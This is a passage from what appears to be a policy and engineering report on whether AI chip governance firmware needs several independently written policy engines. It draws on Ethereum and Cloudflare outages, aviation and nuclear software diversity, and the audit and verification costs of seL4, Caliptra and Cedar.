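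On the call after Holesky, one developer suggested that all execution clients should use a single format for their settings. Another preferred something like a fork ID, a short code that lets clients check whether they follow the same upgrades. A shared file would have prevented the Holesky failure, though an error in that file would have given all five clients the wrong address instead of three. Comparing settings seems safer for governance firmware. Each vendor could enter the specification's values independently and publish a hash of them, and engineers would investigate any mismatch before the policy took effect. This takes very little work, and it would have exposed the error on Holesky, since Erigon and Reth had the right address.

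Besu's developers also concluded that they should stop relying on default values and make the software fail early if a value is missing. On a chip, that failure has to happen during installation, because if the engine doesn't check for a value until it uses it, the chip may already be running someone's training job.

Running several implementations also made the repair harder. The Besu team had paired its client with five consensus clients and found that maintaining five configurations took a lot of time during an incident. It decided to concentrate on the two most stable, Teku and Lighthouse. That was a reasonable choice for a small team, but ChainSafe made the opposite choice with its execution clients.

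### Two engines at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two serious outages in late 2025 while it was moving customers from an old proxy engine to a new one. The proxy examines each request to a website and applies the customer's security rules, so it resembles a policy engine fairly closely. Both outages began when Cloudflare sent a change to its whole network at once.

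| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Cloudflare sent out | An oversized data file for detecting bots | An instruction to switch off an internal testing tool |
| Old engine | Kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero | Returned errors to customers with a common set of rules |
| New engine | Returned errors | Worked normally |
| Duration of the main impact | About three hours | 25 minutes |

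*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by the company's chief executive, describes the first outage. Every few minutes, a database query produces a file of the features that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. A change to database permissions made the query return many rows twice, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The new engine had room for only 200, and its code assumed that the file would never be larger, so it crashed when the larger file arrived.

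The old engine kept running without errors but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a bot. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real people, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

The same bad file could lock one vendor's AI chips and lift the limits on another's without warning. If an engine substitutes zero whenever it cannot read a FLOP count, for example, every training run would appear to be under the cap. The regulator would hear within minutes from customers whose chips had locked, and might well conclude that only their vendor had a problem. The regulator should check the vendors that report nothing just as carefully.

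During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers limited the damage by moving two services back to an earlier version of the proxy, which had a milder form of the fault. This would be difficult with governance firmware, because the root of trust rejects old versions. A second, up-to-date engine stored on the chip could act as the fallback instead, if the approvers were willing to sign both engines.

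The second outage came 17 days later. Engineers were responding to a serious security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, by gradually raising the amount of data that the proxy inspects. An internal testing tool could not handle the increase, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They used an emergency switch made for misbehaving rules, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that calls another set of rules. The old engine skipped the rule, then tried to read its results and crashed because there were none. The error had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves.

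The new engine did not have this error. Cloudflare credits Rust, the new engine's language, which forces programmers to handle missing values in a way that Lua, the old engine's language, does not. The November crash happened in Rust code, however, so switching languages changed which mistakes got through.

Each engine failed completely in one outage and avoided the errors in the other, a better result than most of the programming experiments would suggest. But the diversity was accidental. One company wrote both engines, the second to replace the first, and happened to have customers on both in the same few weeks. Each customer depended on a single engine, so it had no protection of its own.

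After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages, but it had not finished that work by 5 December. It also plans to make the proxy fail open, so that if a file is corrupt, the proxy will use the last good version or pass traffic without a score. That is usually the right choice for a website, but on an AI chip, only using the last good version might be acceptable, and only for a short time.

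### An ambiguous line in the DNS standard

Cloudflare also runs 1.1.1.1, a public service for the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses. On 8 January 2026 a routine update to the service caused failures across the internet, although its answers were correct under one reading of the standard.

The answer to a DNS query often takes two steps. One record might say that www.example.com is an alias for cdn.example.com, and a second record gives the address of cdn.example.com. To save some memory, Cloudflare's new code sometimes put the alias last. Neuteboom (2026), in *What came first*, explains what then happened in programs that read the list once from top to bottom:

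1. The program is looking for www.example.com, so it skips the address of cdn.example.com.
2. It reaches the alias and starts looking for cdn.example.com.
3. The list ends, and the program reports that it has found no address.

The standard C library on most Linux systems works this way, as did three models of Cisco network switch, which restarted repeatedly. Another common Linux program, systemd-resolved, searches the whole list for each name and was unaffected.

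The 1987 standard describes an answer as "possibly preface" by aliases, which may or may not be a rule about order. Cloudflare's programmers originally put the aliases first. They never wrote a test for this because the standard did not clearly require it, so no test failed when a later programmer changed the order. The update spent four weeks in Cloudflare's test environment, and its gradual release had reached 90% of servers before the company declared an incident. Cloudflare's own machines presumably stayed healthy, since the failures were in other people's machines.

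People had known about the gap for a decade. Joe Abley, now at Cloudflare, circulated a draft clarification in 2015 and let it expire. Abley and Neuteboom (2026) revived it after the outage in *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections*, but the working group had not yet found time for their August revision. The draft would require the order that older programs expect. Implementations also differ in how they handle an answer that contains several aliases for one name. Two widely used DNS servers follow the first alias and two others follow the last, according to tests summarised by X L (2026) in *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?*.

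Governance firmware could have this problem wherever one vendor's chips read data written by another's. If the specification does not fix the order of entries in a FLOP log, vendor A's engine might write the newest entry first, while vendor B's might stop at the first entry it has already read. B's chips would then undercount. Both engines would pass their own vendor's tests, and the error might appear only after A released an update that changed the order. Ethereum's specification is much more exact than the one for DNS because it is a working program. Even so, *SpecTrum* (Jeong, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found 27 disagreements between five consensus clients by comparing their results. Most involved rules that the specification leaves implicit, such as what to do when a number grows too large for its field.

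### Chips that do not have to agree

AI chips do not need to agree with one another to work, so Ethereum's thresholds do not apply to them. If vendor A's engine wrongly accepts a policy and vendor B's correctly rejects it, B's chips keep working and their owners lose nothing, whatever A's market share. On Holesky, by contrast, operators with correct clients were stuck too.

In another respect, Ethereum makes separate implementations look better than they would be on AI chips. All its validators do the same job, so the network can lose a quarter of them and still process its users' transactions. AI chips do different jobs for different customers, so an outage like Prysm's would stop the work on every chip it affected.

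A closer comparison is the Lightning Network, which forwards Bitcoin payments through a web of two-party channels. It has four independent implementations and no network-wide vote. *Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?* (Kumar, October 2026) analyses what happened when one of them, Core Lightning, had security problems. On 26 August, Core Lightning's maintainers told operators to upgrade or, if they could not, to disconnect. About 22% of Core Lightning nodes went offline overnight, ten times the usual rate, and a third of those were still offline five weeks later.

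Kumar measured the share of node pairs that could still reach each other. It fell by 24.5 percentage points among Core Lightning nodes but by only 7.8 across the whole network, a drop that would be unusual but possible over two ordinary days. The failure mostly affected users of one implementation, and the same should be true on AI chips.

The nodes that went offline were mostly small ones at the edge of the network. Kumar estimates that losing one large node, which the company ACINQ runs on another implementation, Eclair, would harm the remaining network four times as much as losing all 619 Core Lightning nodes that can forward payments. Counting chips could mislead a regulator in the same way if a small vendor's engine ran in the network controllers that connect everyone else's chips.

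Chips in the same training run depend on one another because they exchange data constantly, and one locked chip can hold up thousands. In Petrie and Aarne's design for a FLOP cap, they also exchange logs. A cluster with chips from three vendors would need all three engines to work and to read each other's logs correctly, so mixing implementations within a cluster adds risk. Most runs already use one type of chip, and regulators should probably accept that and seek variety between clusters.

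The live networks also give a rough idea of how often separate implementations fail together. Of the four Ethereum failures described here that were on the main network, in 2016, 2023, 2024 and 2025, one hit more than one client. Both test-network failures hit several. The earlier fleet arithmetic assumed that a tenth of failures have a common cause. These cases suggest a higher figure, but they are as biased a sample as other well-known failures. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists about 40 problems that developers recorded in 11 clients around the December 2025 upgrade, with at least one in every client. Only the Prysm bug caused a large outage on the main network.

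## How aviation and nuclear power treat software diversity

An Ethereum outage costs operators a little money, so developers can learn from outages as they happen. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to convince a regulator in advance that one shared fault will not cause a disaster. They have disagreed for decades about whether this requires separately written software.

Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe a shared fault in the Ariane 5 rocket, which had two navigation units with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the active unit to handle, and the unit shut itself down, as its designers intended. The backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

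### Airbus and its two kinds of computer

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the surfaces that steer the plane. The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, has five such computers, and any one of them can keep it flying safely. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that the five are of two types, so that one fault cannot disable them all. Thomson-CSF built two around a Motorola processor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the other three around an Intel one.

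Each computer also has two channels with different software. One controls the surfaces and the other monitors it. The A320 therefore carries four software packages where, as Briere and colleagues put it, one would do. A bug in the first type's control software should play out like this:

1. The monitoring channel calculates a different answer. If the gap is large enough and lasts long enough, the computer disconnects itself.
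2. The other computer of the same type takes over. It has the same bug, so it may disconnect too.
3. A computer of the second type takes over, with different software.
4. If all five fail, the pilots still have mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser.

The second type of computer is deliberately simpler. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) says it is more robust because it has fewer functions and less demanding standards of passenger comfort. It also has its own functional specification. Airbus has therefore not tested the arrangement that AI chip vendors would probably use, in which several teams write full engines to one specification. Its approach is closer to pairing a complex engine with a simple checker, except that the simple computer takes over from the complex one instead of vetoing it.

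Briere and colleagues describe software diversity at Airbus as an extra precaution that does not lower the quality required of each program. They admit that it adds development costs.

### Two pairs on one chip

The A320's design suggests an improvement to the two-engine chip, which locks whenever its engines disagree. A chip could carry two pairs of engines. If the first pair agree, the chip follows their decision. If they disagree, the chip turns to the second pair, and locks only if those two also disagree.

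The figures below use the earlier example, in which every engine is wrong in 10% of the hardest 1% of cases and right in all others.

| Arrangement on one chip | False lockdowns per million cases | Missed violations per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two engines, lock if they differ | 1,900 | 100 |
| Three engines, majority vote | 280 | 280 |
| Two pairs, the second deciding if the first disagree | 442 | 118 |

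The second pair prevents about three-quarters of the false lockdowns and lets through only a few more violations. But the chip needs four separately written engines, and an attacker gains a second way to get past them. An input will pass not only if both engines in the first pair wrongly accept it, but also if the first pair disagrees and both engines in the second wrongly accept it.

Someone also has to decide how much disagreement between implementations to tolerate. Briere and colleagues describe setting the limits wide enough to avoid needless disconnections and tight enough that the aircraft can survive any undetected error. Two policy engines that count FLOP slightly differently could be allowed a similar margin. A brief delay before acting on a disagreement would do little harm in a training run that lasts months, but it could give a thief time to copy part of a model.

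### Keeping the two types different

It has become harder to keep the components in the two types of Airbus computer different. Traverse and colleagues report that as the number of component suppliers fell, two teams choosing parts independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree to use different components.

AI chip vendors would have the same trouble with compilers and cryptographic libraries, since there are only a few good ones. Isolation would not solve it. A standards body could ask vendors to list their tools and components and divide the alternatives among themselves, without discussing how to write the engine. Whichever vendor had to give up the best library would dislike this, and it might not be worth doing if the second-best is much worse.

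Airbus has also changed its last-resort flight controls. According to *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), a slide deck by a Boeing engineer, the A380 has an analog electronic backup for surfaces that the A320's mechanical links do not reach, and the A350 has a digital one. The A350's backup is completely separate from the normal system, with its own power supply, and uses only direct control, in which the surfaces broadly follow the pilot's stick.

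### Why Boeing dropped its three-language plan

Boeing originally planned to have the 777's main flight software written three times. The languages were to be C, Ada and PLM, according to *Boeing 777* (Pilgrim, 2002), a newsgroup post by an engineer at the supplier, BAE Systems. Boeing switched to a single Ada program compiled for three different processors. Palin, posting from a GEC-Marconi address, adds that there are also three compilers.

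Hill (1997), in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*, gives the most authoritative explanation of why Boeing chose a single language for the 777. Hill was chief engineer for the plane's embedded software and was answering the charge that Boeing had defied the principles of dissimilar redundancy. He says that both approaches have advantages and disadvantages, and that Boeing made its choice after long study and discussion. The timing of the decision raised Boeing's short-term costs.

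Gillon (2002), in *Re: naval systems*, another post from BAE Systems, says that the change came very late, after three teams had already worked on prototypes, two of them not using Ada. Gillon attributes the change to certain decisions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but does not name them.

The two accounts are compatible, since a regulator's decision could have prompted Boeing's study. Neither gives a detailed technical reason, so the 777 is weak evidence that separately written software does not work. It is better evidence that a company can pay teams to start writing several versions and still prefer a single one. Short-term costs rose, which makes it less likely that Boeing was just looking for a quick saving.

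### What happens if the shared program is wrong

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes. According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), two lanes within a computer can declare the third failed, and the three computers then compare their commands for each control surface and use the middle value.

This works well against a broken processor, and using different processors and compilers should also expose a fault in any one of them. (Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, which can only mean identical in function.) But a mistake in the Ada source would give all nine lanes the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

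Boeing protects against that with a much simpler control path. Four other units, which are mainly analog, normally turn the computers' commands into movements of the control surfaces. In Direct mode, they bypass the computers and take their input straight from the pilot's controls. They enter this mode automatically if all three computers fail, and the pilots can also select it with a switch. Two spoiler panels and a backup control for the stabiliser work mechanically.

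| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Main digital computers | Five, of two types | Three, of one type |
| Software | Four packages | One Ada program |
| Processors | Two kinds | Three kinds |
| If the main program crashes | A computer of the other type takes over | Mainly analog units take over |
| If it gives a plausible wrong answer | The monitoring channel should disagree | The pilots may have to notice and disconnect it |
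| Mechanical controls | Rudder and stabiliser | Two spoiler panels and stabiliser |

The last case is the hardest to handle on a chip. A policy engine that gives the wrong answer without signalling a fault will not trigger an automatic switch to a backup, and a regulator could not give the owner a button to disconnect the engine. Whoever had authority to press it would have to be outside the data centre and would know much less about what the chip was doing.

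Both aircraft have all their software diversity within each aircraft. Every A320 with the same software has the same four packages, so a bug in one package is present across that whole fleet, even if each aircraft can survive it. Airlines get diversity across the fleet only as a side effect of buying from more than one manufacturer.

### What aviation's safety record can show

Traverse and colleagues say that service experience has fully justified having two types of computer, and give two cases. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of the first type overheated, because one batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On one A340 flight, a peculiar fault in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers. The other type of computer was unaffected both times.

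Both causes were in the hardware. The cases support using different parts, which Boeing also does to some extent, but they are not evidence that separately written software has ever saved an Airbus.

The overall record is also inconclusive. The rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if the flight controls had never failed catastrophically in that time, that would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one per 13 million hours, an upper bound 75 times the limit. Showing that the rate was below one per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, with no important changes to the software.

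So regulators do not ask for this kind of proof. Briere and colleagues say that Airbus calculates probabilities for hardware faults but assesses design faults, including software bugs, only qualitatively. Daniels and Tudor note that DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, does not accept statistical estimates of software reliability, although some other industries' standards do. Certification shows that experts were satisfied with how a company developed its software, but it provides no failure rate to apply to AI chips.

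Experts have not always agreed about software diversity. Traverse and colleagues found no clear rule that a design must tolerate its own design faults, unless the manufacturer wants to do less work to assure each part. More recently, according to Daniels and Tudor, the European regulator EASA has advocated using independent software teams in the belief that this prevents common-mode failures. That belief is too strong, given how often the programs written by isolated programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together. The issue was contentious enough that the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities worked on a common reading of the rules in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*.

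### The American nuclear policy

A reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. These systems usually have several redundant channels, which may all run the same software.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its policy on this in 1993, in response to a staff paper called SECY-93-087. It has four parts:

1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough diversity and enough layers of defence to cope with a common-cause failure of the digital system.
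2. The assessment must go through each accident in the plant's safety analysis and suppose that the shared failure happens at the same time. It can use realistic assumptions instead of the very pessimistic ones that are normal in safety analysis.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that gives adequate protection. The applicant must explain why the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The backup need not meet the full standard for safety equipment if its quality is good enough.
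4. Operators must have separate and diverse displays and controls in the main control room, so that they can start critical safety functions by hand.

The policy did not require a second team to write the same program. A plant might use a simple analog circuit, an existing system built for another purpose, or an operator with enough time to act.

In 2023 the Commission revised the policy in response to another staff paper, SECY-22-0076. Applicants can now use a risk-informed approach, in which the depth of the assessment depends on how much a failure would add to the plant's overall risk. They can also rely on measures other than diversity, such as design techniques that make a shared failure less likely, if they can show that these are adequate, and more significant failures require stronger justification. If a failure is significant and the applicant can't show that the other measures are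 enough, the plant still needs a diverse backup. The Commission largely kept the requirement for separate manual controls.

The original method would suit governance firmware because it does not depend on an estimate of how independent the engines are. A regulator would assume that every policy engine in the fleet fails on the same day, and work out what happens if they all lock the chips and what happens if they all permit everything. The lockdown case might show that certain hospitals or power companies need some computing capacity without the firmware. If the engines stopped enforcing a FLOP cap, electricity meters and inspectors might still reveal a very large training run. The American policy would accept these kinds of backup even though they do a different job from a policy engine.

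The 2023 revision is harder to apply to AI chips. Nuclear regulators have detailed models of how each failure contributes to the risk of an accident, but nobody has comparable models for the misuse of chips. Without them, a vendor could argue that almost any failure was insignificant, and the regulator would have little basis for disagreeing.

### Britain and Canada

British regulators asked how much they needed to rely on the Sizewell B reactor's software. The original target for the main protection system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues report that a later study of the plant's risk found that 1 in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate accepted that figure.

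The weaker claim takes much less testing to support. If demands in testing resemble those in the plant, about 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The original target would take about 30,000. The regulator was presumably more comfortable with the weaker claim because a simpler hardwired system backed up the software.

The parties to a treaty could likewise agree to assume a fairly high failure rate for a policy engine and check that inspections and other safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, rather than try to prove that the engine almost never fails. This would not work against attackers, because they do not choose inputs at random.

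Canada's CANDU reactors use two different computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism. Bishop (1995) points out in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the systems therefore don't need to vote. Comparing outputs can cause problems even when both programs are right, because correct programs can give different outputs. Bishop's example is a railway signalling system that can safely stop either of two trains, as long as all its programs choose the same one. Two policy engines could likewise disagree about which of two training runs should get the last of a shared FLOP allowance, and a chip that required them to match would lock even though neither engine had made an error.

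Bishop thinks diversity often helps more between whole systems than between versions of a program, because every version can conform perfectly to the wrong specification. In one experiment he describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Comparing the programs revealed seven faults, all caused by gaps and ambiguities in the requirements rather than by coding or design mistakes. Two of the faults appeared in two programs.

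He considers separately written versions reasonable where the requirements are well established and there is no other way to do the job, as in railway signalling. Counting signatures on a policy file fits that description, but deciding what should count as one training run does not, at least until regulators have had some years of practice.

### What chip designers could borrow

Both industries reserve software diversity for functions whose loss would be catastrophic, and give each one a backup that does less than the main system. In governance firmware, the obvious candidates for such a backup are accepting a new policy, recovering from a bad one, and preventing a stolen model from leaving a data centre. A second implementation of routine usage reporting would be a poor use of reviewers' time.

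A backup also needs regular tests. Briere and colleagues note that a monitoring channel can fail without anyone noticing until the channel it monitors fails too, so Airbus computers test themselves at least once a day, when the aircraft powers up. AI chips may run for months without restarting, so testing only at power-up would be too infrequent. A checker that has stopped working would look the same as one that has found nothing wrong, so the firmware should regularly give it a fake violation and confirm that the checker reports it.

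Bartley says that airlines may fly a 777 for ten days with two of its nine lanes broken, provided they are in different computers, but for only one day with a whole computer out. A regulator could likewise let chips run for a limited time on their remaining engines while a vendor repairs a faulty one. The regulator would then not have to choose immediately between locking the chips and ignoring the fault, and the deadline would stop vendors from putting off the repair indefinitely.

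### Safe states and hostile owners

Shutting down is usually the safe response for a reactor, although it still needs cooling afterwards. CANDU reactors can therefore have two systems that can each stop the reactor alone, even though this causes some unnecessary shutdowns. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but one of its computers can safely disconnect if another is ready to take over. A chip has no equally clear safe state, because a false lockdown and a missed violation can both do serious harm.

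Pilots and reactor operators want the safety system to work, whereas an AI chip's owner may attack its governance firmware. Traverse and colleagues suggest that Airbus's defences against accidents also help against deliberate attacks, but those attacks would come from outsiders.

This makes it dangerous to copy the way aircraft fall back on simpler controls. When the 777 switches to its secondary mode, it loses the features that discourage pilots from exceeding safe limits. That is worthwhile in an emergency because the pilot can still fly the plane. But if a chip's backup had fewer restrictions than its main engine, owners would try to crash the main engine. The backup can be simpler, but it should permit less, much like flexHEG's baseline ruleset. It should also not install new policies. These limits would still hurt honest owners during a real failure, though much less than a complete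 lockdown.

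## What it costs to verify and audit one implementation or several

A second policy engine or a backup checker is only useful to governments that trust it, so they have to pay experts to review it initially and after each update. The cost of these reviews is the main practical objection to separate implementations. But checking five engines costs less than five times as much as checking one, because some of the work is the same however many engines there are, and some grows with the number of vendors even if they all ship identical code.

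### One-off costs and repeated ones

The table includes formal proof, in which a computer checks a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification, and penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in.

| Work | Once for everyone | For each implementation | For each vendor's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writing it and filling its gaps | – | – |
| Code review | – | Reading the engine | Reading the code that connects the engine to the chip |
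| Formal proof | Proof tools and a formal version of the specification | The proof | A model of the processor, if the proof covers machine code |
| Penetration testing | – | Attacks on the engine's logic | Voltage glitches and attacks from other parts of the chip |
| Certification | – | – | A certificate for each build |
| Confirming that chips run the reviewed code | Servers that check signed hashes | – | A list of approved hashes |
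| Updates | Reviewing changes to the rules | Reviewing the new code | New tests and hashes |

Sharing an engine saves most of the costs in the third column but none of those in the fourth. Even the approved hash may differ between vendors, because the same source code compiles to different machine code for different processors.

### A cost formula

Let *v* be the number of vendors and *n* the number of implementations, so *n* is 1 if the vendors share an engine and equal to *v* if each writes its own. The total cost is then:

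C = S + *n*E + *v*I + U(*s* + *n*e + *v*i)

S is the cost of the common work, E the cost of writing and checking one engine, and I the cost of checking one vendor's integration. U is the number of updates, and s, e and i are the corresponding costs of each update.

The figures below are invented, with S set to 60 person-months, E to 100 and I to 20. Each update takes 2 person-months of common work, plus 3 for each engine and 1 for each vendor, and there are 20 updates over five years.

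| Person-months over five years | One vendor | Three, shared engine | Three, separate engines | Five, shared engine | Five, separate engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common work | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Engines | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Integration | 20 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Updates | 120 | 160 | 280 | 200 | 440 |
| Total | 300 | 380 | 700 | 460 | 1,100 |

Separate engines for five vendors cost 2.4 times as much as one shared engine. Each extra engine adds 160 person-months, 60 of them for updates, so a budget that covers only the first release will be much too small.

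*Definition and Analysis of Hardware- and Software-Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Laprie, Arlat and colleagues, 1990) estimates that, in multi-version software, three versions cost 1.8 to 2.7 times as much as one, with an average of 2.25. The invented figures give a similar ratio for the initial work, excluding updates, with three vendors using separate engines costing 2.33 times as much as one vendor.

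Cost is not a strong objection to independent implementations. If a person-month costs $20,000, four extra engines add $12.8 million over five years. Spread over a million accelerators, that is about $13 per chip, and each chip might sell for $30,000.

Reviewers are harder to find than money. If five governments each insist on reading every engine themselves, a shared engine needs five readings and separate engines need 25. Updates would also take longer. Suppose a trusted team of six people reviews each one. At 3 person-months per engine, the team needs two weeks for a shared engine and two and a half months for five separate ones. If updates arrive every three months, the team will have time for almost nothing else. (An urgent repair to one vendor's engine would still take only two weeks, since the other four would not need it.)

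### What it cost to prove seL4 correct

The best-documented proof of this kind is for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Klein et al. (2014) report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, about 9 of which went into general tools. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, or 8 including designing and writing the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives rounder figures of about 25 person-years for the whole project and less than 10 to do it again.

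Suppose policy engines were as hard to prove as seL4. If vendors had started without any tools, the first proved engine would have taken 22.7 person-years and each later one 8, so five would have taken 2.4 times as much work as one. Now that the tools exist, one would take 8 person-years and five would take 40, which is five times as much. Proved engines now take much less work, but sharing one saves a larger fraction of it because less of the work is common to all five.

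The original seL4 work cost $362 per line, which looks reasonable next to the price of ordinary certification. Klein et al. estimated that a repeat would cost $127 per line. They cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of Common Criteria, an international security certification, even though that level provides less assurance.

Student projects and work on a version of the kernel for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before that stage of the proof began in earnest. The proof then uncovered another 144, many of them typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places where a programmer had forgotten to update the code after a change.

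Two teams would probably not make the same typing error, so a second, independently written engine would protect largely against bugs of this kind. Fewer of them remain once a vendor has proved that its engine meets its specification. The remaining errors are more likely to be in the specification itself, and a second engine built from it would share them.

Proofs add work to updates, though. Small optimisations to seL4 that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and a redesign of its scheduler required nine person-months of proof work. A policy update that only changes a number should need no new proof if the original one covers every permitted value, but one that changes what counts as a single training run would almost certainly need a new proof.

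### The Caliptra audits

A conventional security review is far cheaper. In August and September 2023, two consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra, the shared root of trust. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 findings in its read-only code and firmware: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. These include one weakness the consultants found in October when they checked the fixes. By 13 October the Caliptra team had fixed everything except one informational item, whose risk it accepted.

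One of the high-risk flaws could have defeated governance firmware completely. Caliptra checked new firmware with a hashing circuit that the rest of the chip could also use. A malicious component elsewhere on the chip could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra verify a clean file, then run a different one. Every vendor that adopted the design unchanged would have inherited this flaw, but it took only one review to find it for all of them.

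Under the invented figures above, writing and checking one more engine would cost more than 60 reviews of this size. A regulator should therefore compare a second engine with many more reviews of the first, though later reviews will probably find less than earlier ones.

Caliptra's firmware is written mostly in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but it has hundreds of "unsafe" blocks in which programmers can bypass some of those protections. The consultants who reviewed it in 2023 had too little time to read every block, so they concentrated on the ones an outside attacker could reach. They also had to work from an outdated version of one specification because the current draft was private. Someone who saw only a certificate marked "audited" would not learn about either limit.

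Later reviews have covered more of the design. The slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) list the circuits, read-only code and firmware as audited, and list a review of the kit that vendors use to write their own firmware for Caliptra's subsystem as planned. Caspia Technologies (2026) announced in May that its AI-assisted tool had found 10 critical items and over 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra's 300,000 lines of circuit description. Caspia was advertising the tool and gave details of only one type of problem, in which a glitch can push a circuit into a protected state, so these counts are weak evidence of how many of the items an attacker could exploit.

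Each vendor's integration still needs its own review. The CHIPS Alliance lets chip makers choose components such as the clock circuitry and, in some configurations, the source of random numbers. A poor source could make one vendor's keys easy to guess even if the shared code is sound. In the version that Kisliakov and colleagues reviewed, another part of the vendor's chip had to load Caliptra's firmware, so a customer had to trust that part too.

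Manufacturers cannot use the Caliptra name until their product has passed a trademark audit, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. The *v*I term in the formula includes the cost of this audit and of checking defences against physical attacks. Kisliakov and colleagues compare adding software defences against glitches to "whack-a-mole" and say the most effective defences are in hardware, which differs between vendors.

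### Reviews and certificates that expire with each update

The 2023 audit followed a scheme called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which the Open Compute Project runs for data-centre firmware. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain how a review works:

1. The reviewer and vendor agree on a threat model, which describes the attacks the device should withstand.
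2. The reviewer examines the firmware at one of three levels. The first covers attacks from outside the device, the second adds attacks between its components, and the third adds physical attacks.
3. The vendor gets a detailed private report, makes repairs and can ask for a retest.
4. If the vendor requests it, the reviewer produces a short report for publication.

SAFE assessments do not give a pass or fail result. A regulator could use the method but would need a rule about which findings block a release, and could not leave publication to the vendor. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that a companion standard, SOLID, has set minimum requirements since January 2026. However, according to Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, vendors declare their own compliance, and reviewers check the declarations during SAFE assessments.

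Microsoft reported that AMD was among the first companies to try publishing a short report under the scheme, for its MI300X AI GPUs. Microsoft also said the reviews complement Caliptra, which can prove what firmware a chip is running but not that the firmware is sound.

The Open Compute Project wanted repeat reviews because customers often commissioned a review only when they bought a device, and so missed flaws introduced by later updates. Under SAFE, the vendor lists what has changed since the last reviewed version, and the reviewer concentrates on those changes. This makes *e* much smaller than *E*, but the reviewer can miss old mistakes that a change exposes, like the one behind Cloudflare's outage of December 2025.

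Formal certification takes even longer. FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, and each certificate applies to specified versions of a module. In 2024 and 2025, vendors commonly waited more than a year for a certificate. If a vendor waits one year and releases new firmware every three months, it will have released four newer versions by the time the certificate arrives.

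Vendors can avoid much of this by certifying only the cryptographic library, which changes rarely, and keeping the policy engine outside it. The easiest option is then for all vendors to use the same certified library. Five vendors would not each have to wait for their own library to be certified, but a flaw in the shared one could cause all their engines to fail.

### How Amazon checks Cedar against a second version

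Extra implementations also make verification easier. An example is Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its engine takes the rules and a request and returns "allow" or "deny", much as a policy engine on a chip does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes how Amazon wrote the Cedar engine twice. The production version is in Rust, and a simpler model is in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Engineers prove general properties of the model, for example that it denies any request no rule permits. They then use differential testing to check that the two versions agree. A program generates random rules, data and requests, and both versions decide each request.

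The proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Differential testing and random tests of other properties found 21 more bugs in various parts of Cedar, including some that code review and ordinary tests had missed.

Customers run only the Rust version. The model does not need to be fast, fit on a chip or withstand attacks, so it costs far less than a second production engine. A standards body could pay for one such model and let every vendor test against it. The cost would then be part of S, which does not grow with the number of vendors. The drawback is that each vendor will change its engine to match the model, even where the model is wrong.

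A policy engine would be harder to test than Cedar because its output can depend on months of earlier messages from other chips. The test generator would need to produce long sequences of events in which data returns to its source, logs arrive late and chips restart. Random tests rarely include the worst combinations of these events, so engineers would have to steer the generator towards them.

### One operation or two

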